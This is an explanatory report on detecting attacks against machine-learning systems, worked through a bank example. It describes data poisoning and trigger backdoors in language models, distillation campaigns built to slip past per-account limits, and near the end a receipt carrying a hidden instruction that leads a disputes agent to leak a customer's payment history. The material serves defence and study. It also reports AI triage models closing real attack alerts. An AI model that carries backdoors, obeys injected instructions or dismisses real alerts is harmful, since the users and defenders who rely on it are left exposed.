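The scores of 96 and 98% on the set of 100 alerts are impressive, but half of those alerts were real, while almost all of the bank's are false. If Claude 4.5 Sonnet closed 92% of the bank's 10,000 daily false alerts, 800 would remain alongside the ten real ones. GPT-5 closed all 80 false alerts in the two sets, but with so few alerts tested, its true error rate on false alerts could still be nearly 4%, which would leave the bank with almost 400 a day.

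Tsegai and colleagues found that models close real alerts because they often treat an empty log search as evidence of innocence, even though they might have searched in the wrong place. One method dismissed 98.6% of real alerts when all its searches came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one returned something. Asking a model to review its own decision made the results worse. In one version, the review corrected 16 mistakes but introduced 79 new ones.

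The system therefore divides the work between agents. One gathers evidence and commits to a decision, another challenges that decision without seeing the first's reasoning, and a judge rules on the dispute or asks for more evidence. The system closes an alert only when it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or has completed a sufficiently thorough investigation. This reduced the share of attack alerts missed from 40.4% to 3.1%. The system passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, close to the ideal of 18%, the share that were real.

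However, the test was easier than it looks, because two detection rules, both for web-server errors, produced 220 of the 225 real alerts and none of the false ones. Someone who knew this could have forwarded every alert from those two rules and missed only five real ones, with no false alarms and no language model. The models were not given this information, so the comparison between methods is still informative, but 3.1% is not a reliable estimate for a bank whose real and false alerts come from the same rules. GPT-4.1 also dates from April 2025, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

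Canale's results with Gemini 4 suggest that a newer model alone does not solve the problem. When the model was allowed to close any alert, it reduced false alarms from 32.7 to 3.3 a day, but it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found. An evaluation that counted only closed false alarms would miss those lost attacks.

Canale then limited the model's authority. Rare, severe signals and alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more went straight to analysts, and the model could close other alerts only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9. The detectors were also better, and found 127 of 209 attacks. False alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, and no detected attack was lost. However, the rules sent 102 of the detected attacks to analysts regardless of the model's decision, so that decision mattered for only 25. In three further simulations, the model's decision mattered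 for 23 attacks, and it lost four of them.

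## Signs of attack during training

Some attacks on training leave much more evidence for alerts to detect than others. Copying a model with a stolen password creates several log entries within minutes, but poisoning a few hundred training examples may change nothing that engineers normally watch, either during the run or in the tests afterwards.

### Why poisoning can leave loss and accuracy unchanged

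The bank's run 2291 trained on 300 fraudulent payments with the label "honest". Suppose the 36 data files held 30 million payments in all. For each payment, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the payment's label. Early in training, the model has learned roughly what fraud looks like and gives each of the 300 only a 5% chance of being honest, so each has a loss of −ln(0.05) ≈ 3.0. Their effect on the average is:

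300 × 3.0 / 30,000,000 = 0.00003

An average loss that would otherwise be 0.212 becomes 0.21203. This increase disappears from the loss curve once the model has fully learned the backdoor, because the model then associates the unusual merchant code with the label "honest" and the loss on those payments falls almost to zero.

Test accuracy stays normal if the test payments lack the merchant code. It can rise slightly if the bank picked its test payments at random from the same files, because the test set includes some of the wrongly labelled payments and the backdoored model's predictions match those labels.

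### 250 documents

Language models train on far more data than the bank's model, much of it from public websites that anyone can edit. Researchers once assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of this data, an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Half of the models were trained on the usual amount of data for their size, about 20 tokens per weight. The others, all from the two smallest sizes, were trained on half or double that amount.

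The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document began like ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They measured this by comparing the perplexity of each model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, and it rises as text becomes harder to predict. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged.

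With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200.

| Weights | Training tokens | Share of tokens in the 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

As models grow, the attacker's work stays the same but the poisoned share of the data shrinks, so any statistic averaged over the whole dataset becomes less sensitive to the poisoning. Even if every poisoned token in the largest run had a loss 10 higher than normal, the average loss would rise by only 0.000016.

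Ordinary tests did not reveal the attacks either. Souly and colleagues also trained a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German at a trigger. It stayed in English without the trigger, even when given a similar-looking phrase. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, so that the model would comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. Success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

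The figure of 250 comes from one simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights, and a more complicated behaviour might need more examples. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, but the team did not test whether backdoors planted in early training survive realistic safety training.

### Examining one example at a time

If the average hides the poison, engineers can log the loss of every example separately. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), by Yige Li and colleagues, made this idea popular. They noticed that image classifiers learn poisoned examples much faster than clean ones, because a trigger is a simpler clue than the shape of a cat or a lorry. Their method sets aside the examples whose loss falls suspiciously early, then trains the model to unlearn them. In the bank's run, the pattern might look like this (the figures are invented):

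| Payment | Loss, first pass | Third pass | Last pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary honest payment | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Fraud that closely resembles an honest payment | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Fraud that a clerk labelled "honest" by mistake | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Poisoned payment with the merchant code | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.01 |

A low loss alone would not reveal the poison, since millions of honest payments have one too. The steep fall in loss is more useful because it separates the poison from the clerk's mistake, which follows no pattern that the model could learn quickly. But the loss can also fall steeply for innocent payments with an easy clue, such as a new merchant whose customers are all honest, and a large model may eventually memorise the clerk's mistake as well.

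The method is also poorly suited to datasets in which only a small share of the examples is poisoned. Li and colleagues worked mostly with datasets in which 10% of the images were poisoned, 10,000 times the share in the bank's files. And the method needs several passes through the data to track how the loss on each example falls, whereas a large language model may be trained on most documents only once.

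A single loss reading can still help detect an attack. The random tokens in the 250 documents came from a vocabulary of about 200,000, so the lowest loss a model can achieve on them is roughly ln(200,000) ≈ 12 per token, several times the loss on normal prose. If losses were logged by document, these documents would rank near the top, along with much harmless material such as encoded files and tables of random numbers. The language-switching attack would probably not stand out in the same log, because the loss on ordinary German sentences is normal.

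Gradients contain more information. The 300 poisoned payments all have similar gradients, which change the weights to link the merchant code to honesty. Engineers can search for groups of examples whose gradients share an unusual direction, but storing the gradients can be difficult. A fraud model with 10,000 weights of 4 bytes each produces 40 KB of gradient per payment, or 1.2 TB for 30 million payments, which a bank could store. For a model with 13 billion weights, the gradient of a single document takes up 26 GB at 2 bytes per weight, so engineers have to keep a compressed version or only part of it.

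Activations, the intermediate numbers that a model calculates on the way to its answer, take less work to examine because engineers can collect them after training by running the data through the finished model once. The poisoned payments should form a separate group among those labelled "honest", since the model calculates that answer in an unusual way for them. Legitimate payments, such as students' night-time purchases, may also form a group, so the investigator has to check where each group's records came from. Legitimate records are unlikely to have all arrived in one upload at 02:31.

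*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft, describes a scanner for finished language models. The scanner gets poisoned models to reproduce fragments of the poisoned data they memorised, then looks for the unusual attention patterns and outputs that triggers cause. It recovered working triggers that it had not been given. A developer could run such a scan on checkpoints as well as on the final model. Filtering the data cannot replace this kind of test. In a 2025 experiment by Bouaziz and colleagues, cited by Souly and colleagues, a model learned a secret response to a prompt that appeared nowhere in its training data.

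### Hashes and upload logs

A changed hash is stronger evidence than any of these statistics, but it shows only that a file has changed since the bank first calculated its hash. It cannot reveal data that was already poisoned by then. The 250 documents would have passed every later check, as would a poisoned web page that a developer copied in good faith. That risk is substantial. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia.

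Upload logs help even with data that arrived poisoned, because they let engineers calculate the loss for each source. Suppose file 5d20 is a small late addition with 2,000 payments, 300 of them poisoned. Its average loss early in training is:

(1,700 × 0.212 + 300 × 3.0) / 2,000 ≈ 0.63

That is three times the average of the other files, although the same 300 payments moved the overall average by only 0.00003. An attacker who spreads the poison over many sources weakens this signal but leaves more entries in the upload log. A high loss doesn't prove an attack, since a file of unusually difficult fraud cases would also have a high loss.

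### Five months of failures at ByteDance

Insiders can attack training without altering the data. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for tampering with code to disrupt model training. *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* cites an internal memo that places the tampering in June and July and mentions one research project. ByteDance rejected rumours that the disruption had involved more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars, according to the South China Morning Post's report on the lawsuit.

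ByteDance and its former intern still disagree about what happened. In *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒* (Yang, 2026), the intern admits to stopping another intern's jobs about five times over roughly ten days but denies poisoning anything. *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (ifeng, 2026) reports that a court ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and that ByteDance has appealed.

In 2024, former colleagues alleged anonymously that the attacks had gone on much longer, for at least two months, and had harmed nearly 30 employees, according to ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs*. *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, a later report by accusers, alleged that the attacks lasted five months and damaged at least two projects. In October 2026, five people repeated the allegations under their own names, according to Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026). ifeng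 checked some of these witnesses and found that two were joint first authors of a paper on one of the affected projects.

The fullest reconstruction, Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026), relies mainly on this one-sided testimony. It begins in March 2024, when an image generator training on fewer than 100 processors started to produce noise. The researcher in charge spent weeks adjusting training settings and checking the storage system. According to the former colleagues, somebody had corrupted the stored numbers representing the image captions. The average, spread and overall size of these numbers stayed normal, so routine checks found nothing. Training recovered after the researcher downloaded fresh files and restricted access to them.

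The trouble then spread to Goku, a video-generation project on about 100 machines. At first its runs stopped every two or three days, and later every two or three hours. The loss jumped without warning. One machine would produce extreme values while the others produced normal ones, then pass every test once engineers had isolated it. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock. The intern attended the daily troubleshooting meetings and could hear what the engineers planned to check next.

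On 30 July an engineer stopped looking at the training code and examined the system software of a machine that kept failing. A file in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, differed from the official version. The machine's log showed logins only by the people responsible for it and by the intern, who had no permission to access it.

| What staff saw | What they suspected or checked | Record that could have exposed tampering |
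|---|---|---|
| Images turned to noise | Training settings, storage faults | Hash of the stored caption data, compared with its hash when first written |
| Extreme values on one machine | Network faults, numerical precision | Hashes of the machine's library files, compared with the official release |
| Nobody could repeat a run exactly | Unstable software | List of the examples that each processor read |
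| One process ended and the whole job froze | Lost network messages | Log of which account or program ended the process |

None of these records requires machine learning, and the login log already existed. The engineers had plenty of telemetry about the model's behaviour but apparently did not compare it with records of who had access to the machines. The former colleagues claim that some of the telemetry was also wrong, because altered code doubled the size of each training step while the logged values stayed normal. This could happen because the program that took the steps also reported them. A separate program could have recalculated the step size from two successive checkpoints.

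Detection took up to two months according to ByteDance and more than four according to the former colleagues. Such cases can lead to prison sentences. Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports that an algorithm engineer was sentenced to five years and ten months in Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model.

### Faults that look like sabotage

The engineers at ByteDance had good reason to suspect their hardware. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 processors, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and traced most of them to hardware. At the same failure rate, a cluster of 800 processors would have one interruption every 2.6 days. Goku's early rate of one stop every two or three days was therefore about what a healthy cluster of that size might have, but its later rate was more than 20 times as high. With a baseline of failures per processor-hour,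 the engineers would have seen the increase within a day or so, although they could not have told from it whether the cause was sabotage or a bad network switch.

Loss spikes also have innocent causes. Google's engineers reported about 20 of them in the training of PaLM, a large language model from 2022. They restarted from a checkpoint before each spike and skipped a few hundred batches, after which training continued normally. When they trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, no spike occurred, so the cause was the combination of those batches and the model's state at the time. Spikes can also come from bad data, such as a corrupt file, or from a faulty chip that miscalculates without reporting an error.

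Engineers can separate these causes by repeating the step with one thing changed.

| Cause of the spike | Same batch on another machine | Same machine with freshly installed software | Same batch from a different checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt batch | Returns | Returns | Usually returns |
| Unlucky combination of weights and data | Returns | Returns | Disappears |
| Faulty chip | Disappears | May return | May return |
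| Altered software on one machine | Disappears | Disappears | May return |

These tests require a run that engineers can repeat with the same data in the same order. Small numerical differences between repeats are normal because rounding depends on the order in which processors add numbers. If the settings fix the order of training examples, a change in that order deserves investigation even when the loss looks healthy.

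Rare faults are harder to test for. If a machine fails in one run out of 100, engineers need about 300 clean repeats to be 95% confident that the fault has gone. Comparing the machine's files with the official versions takes minutes and doesn't depend on the fault reappearing, so it makes sense to do that first.

### Hijacked processors

An intruder who only wants computing power has no reason to touch the model. The ShadowRay attacks, which Patel and colleagues date to September 2023, targeted clusters running Ray, open-source software that spreads jobs over many machines. Ray accepted jobs from anyone who could reach its control interface, and many companies had left that interface open to the internet. Oligo Security, which named the campaign, found intruders mining cryptocurrency on the clusters. In November 2025 it reported a second campaign that spread from one cluster to the next.

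High hardware use is weak evidence of mining, because a training cluster is supposed to be busy. Comparing it with the scheduler's records can provide much stronger evidence. Run 2291 used four processors for six hours, or 24 processor-hours. If the machines' logs show 40 processor-hours for that night, something else used the other 16. This comparison fails when the intruder submits work through the scheduler, as Ray allowed. The job then appears in the records like any other, but without an employee's name, because a system that doesn't check who is submitting a job cannot log who submitted it.

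A list of running processes helps reveal an attack if the security team knows which programs should be running. A training machine that starts from a fixed system image runs the same few programs every time, so an unknown one is easy to spot. On a researcher's machine, where new programs appear daily, an attacker's program could pass for an experiment. On either machine, a hash of the program file is better evidence than the program's name, which anyone can change.

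Outbound traffic is usually the clearest sign. A miner has to contact an outside computer to collect work and return results, whereas the bank's training job contacts only the storage system and the model registry. Theft of the training data would be even more visible, because copying 30 million payments at 1 KB each would send 30 GB out of the network. Traffic records would also show if an agent reached beyond its assigned machines during a training or test run.

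### Stolen credentials on training platforms

Many companies train models on a commercial platform, where an intruder with an employee's password can use the normal menus. IBM's X-Force team simulated such attacks on three platforms. In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson describe entering Azure Machine Learning by phishing a data scientist, BigML through a key left in public code, and Google Cloud Vertex AI through an engineer's workstation. The intruder then followed similar steps on each platform, checking that the credential worked, listing the projects, then the datasets and models, and downloading what looked valuable. On Vertex AI, the intruder had to export to cloud storage and then copy from there, and each step can leave a log entry.

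Hawkins and Thompson found "a lack of public detection rules" for such misuse, so a company that had collected the right logs would still have had to write its own searches. Some logs may also be missing. The advice for Vertex AI includes turning on data access audit logs, without which a company might have no record of who read a dataset. BigML's access keys never expire, so a key that leaked years ago may still work.

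Hawkins's follow-up, *Becoming the trainer*, supplied some of the missing rules and covered two more products, Amazon SageMaker and the open-source MLflow. IBM's *Becoming the Trainer* (2025), the slides for a talk on the same research, lists the rules for Azure and SageMaker among its new contributions.

| Platform and attack | Events that the rule looks for | Who else might cause them |
|---|---|---|
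| SageMaker, theft of a model | ListModels, DescribeModel, GetBucketVersioning and GetObject, from one account and address within 24 hours | A data scientist who compares models |
| SageMaker, replacement of a model | The same events plus PutObject, an upload | A data scientist who corrects a model |
| SageMaker, hostile start-up script on a notebook | A new start-up configuration, followed by a stop and restart of the notebook | An administrator who installs software |
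| Azure, replacement of a model | Reads of the model and its data store, with a download (GetBlob) and an upload (PutBlob) | A data scientist who corrects a model |
| MLflow, theft of a model | Requests for stored model files in the web server's log | An automatic release job |

These rules are useful because they combine events that are each routine alone. When Hawkins ran the Azure and SageMaker rules on the simulated attacks, they identified the compromised accounts, but Hawkins doesn't report the rate of false alarms, which could be high. If the bank has 40 data scientists and each corrects one model a week, the replacement rule would fire eight times per working day, or about 2,000 times a year. MLflow also needs extra settings to record the requests, and the bank must then send the logs to its SIEM.

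Palo Alto Networks' *ML artifacts destruction* documents an alert in a commercial product that detects the destruction of models and related files. The alert uses audit logs from Amazon or Google and learns from 30 days of activity. An owner would eventually notice the loss without it, but perhaps too late to recover what was destroyed.

The bank can cut the 2,000 false alarms by adding lineage to the replacement rule. When a data scientist corrects a model properly, a recorded training run produces the new weights, and that run's record includes their hash, as the record for run 2291 includes 9c41. If someone uploads weights whose hash matches no recorded run, the bank has a reason to block the release, whichever account made the upload. This check would not catch an intruder who poisoned the data and let the bank's own training job produce the model.

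## Signs of attack on deployed models

Model extraction leaves no unusual logins or downloads, unlike copying weights from the registry, but the prediction log records every query the attacker makes.

### Distances between queries

An early way to detect model theft was to measure the distances between one client's queries. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *PRADA*. Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution, and they expected the distances between an honest client's images to do the same. The simulated thieves started with natural or random images, then calculated new ones to learn as much as possible from each answer. The calculated images produced many distances of nearly the same size.

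The test runs separately for each client:

1. For every new query, the software finds the closest earlier query that the model put in the same class, and records the distance.
2. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards any that lie more than three standard deviations from the average.
3. It calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic W, which is close to 1 when the remaining distances follow a bell curve.
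4. It raises an alarm if W is below a threshold.

The statistic multiplies the distances x, sorted from smallest to largest, by fixed weights a that statisticians have worked out for a bell curve:

W = (sum of a × x)² / sum of (x − average)²

For five distances, the weights are −0.665, −0.241, 0, 0.241 and 0.665. An honest client with distances of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 gets W = 3.14² / 10 ≈ 0.99. A thief with distances of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 gets W = 3.32² / 20 ≈ 0.55.

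| Model under attack | Threshold | False alarms | Queries before the alarm, one figure per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.96 | None | 120, 130 and 5,560 |
| Traffic signs | 0.87 | None | 430, 550 and 5,020, with one attack missed |
| Traffic signs | 0.94 | 0.1%, leaving out one group of honest clients | 430, 440, 440 and 5,020 |

Most of these alarms came early. The two quickest came after about 8% of each attack's 1,600 queries. The slowest came after more than half of 10,000 queries, although Juuti and colleagues point out that this attack also learns slowly. The group left out at the 0.94 threshold sent successive photographs of the same road sign, as a car would while approaching it. The distances between these images were far from normally distributed, so the group set off many false alarms.

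Later attacks weakened detectors of this kind, and *D-ADD* (2025), a study of defences against model theft, calls the remaining gap between honest and malicious scores "subtle". Attacks on language models are even harder to detect, because people ask these models about almost anything. *DistillGuard* (2026) assumes that a provider can't tell a single distillation query from a legitimate one. It tested nine ways of altering a model's answers to make them less useful for training, and most gave little protection. Providers therefore look for patterns across many queries.

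### The distillation campaigns of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and an answer.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods across accounts |
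| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

The three figures add up to about 16.6 million exchanges, which matches the total and averages roughly 690 per account. MiniMax was responsible for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges.

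Some of this evidence shows only who was behind the accounts. Repetition was the sign of distillation itself. In Anthropic's example, a prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, as any customer's might. Variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Moonshot's accounts were harder to connect because they were of several types.

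Repetition does not prove theft. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, notes that every common distillation method also has harmless uses. For example, companies routinely ask one model to grade another's answers, and a distiller can use such grades for training.

In the same month, Google and OpenAI both reported attempts to extract outputs from their models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally shows only in summary. Google blamed companies and researchers around the world for such attempts but named none. OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo about DeepSeek; the Taipei Times (2026) report on it gives no counts of accounts or exchanges. According to OpenAI, accounts linked to DeepSeek employees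 used third-party routing services to hide their origin, and the employees wrote code to "obtain outputs for distillation in programmatic ways" (memo quoted by Just Security).

The three companies also differ on timing. Google reports that its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the model's reasoning, which prevented at least part of the harm. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training, but MiniMax had obtained 13 million answers by the time the campaign ended. OpenAI told lawmakers that distillation had continued despite its attempts to stop it.

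*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the US think tank CNAS, cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges amount to 150 to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens in one fine-tuning stage of its R1 model. Google's 100,000 prompts would come to 1 to 2.5 billion tokens by Lambert's method.

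All these accounts come from companies describing their competitors and cover only the campaigns those companies noticed. Neither Anthropic nor Google says how many honest customers its detectors flagged.

### Why limits on each account fail

Anthropic later accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign, which ran from 22 April to 5 June 2026. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters story, puts it at 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. Spread evenly over 45 days, that is:

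28,800,000 / (25,000 × 45) ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day

One busy person could send that many. A limit of 500 a day would not have affected the campaign, and a limit of 20 would have reduced it by less than a quarter while annoying many paying customers.

The bank has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its CUSUM detector caught a thief who added 150 queries an hour to one merchant's traffic. If the thief spread those queries evenly across 50 merchants' credentials, each merchant's traffic would rise by only three queries an hour, or 0.03 standard deviations, well below the detector's slack of 0.5. Totaling the traffic of all merchants would not help, because the bank handles about 120,000 payments an hour and an extra 150 would not stand out. To detect the thief, the bank would have to examine the right 50 merchants together.

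Campaigns differ widely in how much traffic they send through each account. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for a campaign that ran 151 million exchanges through just over 3,500 accounts in three months. That is roughly 470 per account per day, enough to trigger a volume limit, and all the accounts used one fixed prompt. A reseller, by contrast, forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about six per account per day.

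Collection of training data through resellers is particularly hard to detect. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells people in China, including students, professors and programmers, access to American models at 70 to 90% below the official price. Some resellers save their customers' questions and the models' answers, and sell them to companies that train models. These are ordinary questions from real people, so nothing in their wording shows that the answers will become training data.

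CNAS sorts the signs into four groups: what the prompts ask for, who the account holder appears to be, where the requests come from, and how the account behaves over time. A developer sees all four for its own customers, but a campaign can also spread over several companies. If the same operator also reaches the model through a cloud company, the developer may see very little of that traffic. Amazon, for example, promises its customers not to share their inputs and outputs with the companies that supply the models. CNAS proposes that providers exchange hashes of suspicious prompts, although ordinary hashes would miss the reworded versions that Anthropic described.

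### Comparing groups of accounts

A detector can test a group of accounts instead of one. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares a window of traffic with a store of past benign queries. The window can cover a single account, a group of accounts or the whole service. The detector checks whether the window as a whole has shifted from the stored queries, rather than judging each query.

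Khilar tested whether queries alone are enough to decide which accounts to group. The test used a public collection of real chatbot conversations and treated each internet address as an account. Khilar inserted a campaign of 50 accounts into each week of the data, which together sent about 1,640 questions from a set of maths problems. The software turned every question into a list of numbers that represents its topic. It calculated how each account's topics differed from those of the previous four weeks, then searched for accounts that differed in the same direction.

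In 17 weeks of data that Khilar held back until the end, three versions of this detector caught the campaign in 86 to 100% of weeks and gave false alarms in about 2%. During development, tests of single accounts caught it in at most 1% of weeks. A test of the whole window using maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all inputs together, caught it in 60% of weeks but gave false alarms in nearly 12%.

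These results have major limitations. The 50 accounts made up 14 to 50% of all accounts in each test, and when the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable. A campaign of 25,000 accounts on a service with millions of customers could easily fall below that share. Ordinary users also behave alike at times, for instance when hundreds of students get the same homework, and a campaign stands out only if it is more unusual than that week's most unusual group of honest users. Customers who used three or ten accounts to test a model on maths problems set off one version of the detector in about 80% of weeks. In a real campaign, that version seldom flagged innocent accounts, but it found only 12 to 31% of the guilty ones.

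Khilar also measured how much the thief has gained by the time of the alert by training a small model on the answers collected so far and giving it a maths test. Before this training, the model answered 3.5% of the questions correctly.

| Point in the campaign | Queries sent | Gain in the test score |
|---|---|---|
| First alert, typical case | About 1,600 | 8.8 points |
| First alert under a stricter rule against false alarms | About 4,900 | 12.7 points |
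| No alert | 10,000 | 15.9 points |

Even the quicker alert came after the thief had made more than half of the gain available from 10,000 queries. A second model, which already had most of the skill, got its whole improvement from the first 100 queries. An alert can therefore stop an extraction before it is complete, but the thief keeps what it has already learned, and for some skills the alert will nearly always come too late.

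### Accounts that take turns

The timing of queries can reveal accounts that are being used together to extract a model, even when the content of the queries does not. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) starts from the fact that some program has to decide which account sends the next request. Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, and each copy waits for an answer before it sends another request through a different account. About eight accounts are then busy at any moment, and activity rotates among the accounts in a way that it would not among 40 unrelated customers.

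Khilar measures turn-taking with a ratio:

R = variance of the number of busy accounts / sum of the accounts' separate variances

If each account is busy a fifth of the time, its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the 40 variances add up to 6.4. For unrelated customers, the number of busy accounts also has a variance of 6.4, so R is 1, and the number would vary between about 3 and 13. With the eight copies, the number stays close to 8, so its variance and R are both near zero.

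The method works best when another alarm has already identified part of a campaign. Khilar started from a fifth of a campaign's accounts and ranked all other accounts by how closely their timing matched. For several kinds of account-sharing program, the AUC was between 0.92 and 1.00 within 20 minutes, including in a test among 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts from a commercial service. Without any known accounts to start from, the method failed to find the campaigns Khilar had added to that service's traffic. It also cannot distinguish a thief from a company that spreads its own work over several keys, so somebody has to check what the accounts are used for.

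Providers' detection seems to have improved since February. Khilar cites a provider's report that its classifiers often ban distillation accounts less than two hours after they join a campaign, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. At the average pace of the Alibaba campaign, an account would get about two answers in that time. The two-hour figure covers only the accounts the classifiers recognise, and even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% could mean 1,000 wrongful bans among a million honest customers.

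### Stolen access to paid models

Other intruders want to use a model rather than copy it. In an attack that security researchers call LLMjacking, they steal an access key (also called an access token) and run up charges on its owner's account. The bank is exposed to this attack if its disputes agent runs on an outside company's language model and the bank pays by the amount of text processed. The following log is invented.

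| Time | Requests made with the bank's key | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | One very short request from a new address | An engineer checks a connection |
| 02:11 | A request for the list of available models | New software starts up |
| 02:12 | A request to a large model that the bank has never used, which the provider refuses | Somebody tries out a model |
| 02:13 | The same request to another model, which succeeds | The same person tries again |
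| 02:40 | 900 requests a minute from 60 addresses, against a usual three | A backlog of disputes |

The first four entries are precursors, in which somebody is testing whether the key works and what it gives access to. After that, the thief or the thief's customers start to use it. The bank can rule out a backlog by comparing the provider's log with its agent's log. If the provider logged 900 calls a minute and the agent recorded only three, the other 897 came from somebody else.

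If each of the 900 requests uses 2,000 tokens at €10 per million, they cost €18 a minute, or about €26,000 a day. The security company Sysdig, which coined the name LLMjacking in 2024, estimated that a victim could lose over $46,000 a day.

| When the bank reacts | Loss by then |
|---|---|
| 02:13, after the fourth entry | A few cents |
| 02:45, after an alert on the number of requests | €90 |
| 09:00, after someone reads a daily spending report | €6,840 |
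| After 30 days, when the invoice arrives | About €780,000 |

An alert here can prevent nearly all of the cost of the key's theft, though not the theft itself. The bank can also ask the provider for a spending limit, which caps the loss even if nobody reads the alerts.

Stolen credentials can cause more than financial harm. CNAS describes a service that resold stolen credentials for OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The service's users made deepfake images of people without their consent. Microsoft sued the operators in December 2024, naming defendants in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain. In such a case, the provider's log attributes the images to the key's owner.

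A series of token thefts followed in autumn 2026. On 4 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* that hackers were harvesting AI access tokens for LLMjacking and using AI tools to speed up their attacks. The three companies named in the headline all sell services to software developers.

A breach at a supplier makes early warning harder. If a thief steals the bank's key from a company that stores it for the bank, the bank's own logs contain no trace of the theft, and the first sign the bank can see is the request at 02:10. To get an earlier warning, the bank could store a fake key with the same supplier as a tripwire. A thief who tests all the stolen keys may set off the alarm before using the real one.

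### Deceptive inputs

Deceptive inputs threaten any model that must recognise something an adversary wants to hide. Patel and colleagues cite work by the company Skylight in which such inputs got past malware detectors.

The evidence in the bank's logs depends on how the fraudster found a change that gives a fraudulent payment a low score. A fraudster who experiments on the live model leaves a series of similar payments. The input log might contain 11 payments in 20 minutes that differ only slightly, and the output log might show their scores falling from 0.91 to 0.31. The bank blocked the first ten, so each of those entries looks like a success for the model. An alert on a run of similar payments with falling scores could fire before the eleventh goes through and the bank loses money.

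Juuti and colleagues warn that a thief can instead use a stolen copy of a model to prepare such inputs. The bank's logs then contain only a single payment with an ordinary low score, and the bank learns of the fraud when the customer complains. By then it has lost that payment and any others the fraudster has sent. Signs of extraction are therefore an early warning of evasion too, and a bank that finds them has grounds to replace the model as well as block the account.

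### Prompt injection and the order of events

The bank's disputes agent reads text written by outsiders, including receipts from merchants. Suppose a dishonest merchant hides an instruction in a receipt to send the merchant the customer's payment history. The agent uses the same few tools for thousands of disputes, and the tool-call log for this dispute has the same five events as an ordinary case.

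| Step | Ordinary case | Case with the hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the customer's complaint | Read the customer's complaint |
| 2 | Email the merchant | Read the merchant's receipt |
| 3 | Read the merchant's receipt | Search a year of the customer's payments |
| 4 | Search a year of the customer's payments | Email the merchant |
| 5 | Write the decision in the case file | Write the decision in the case file |

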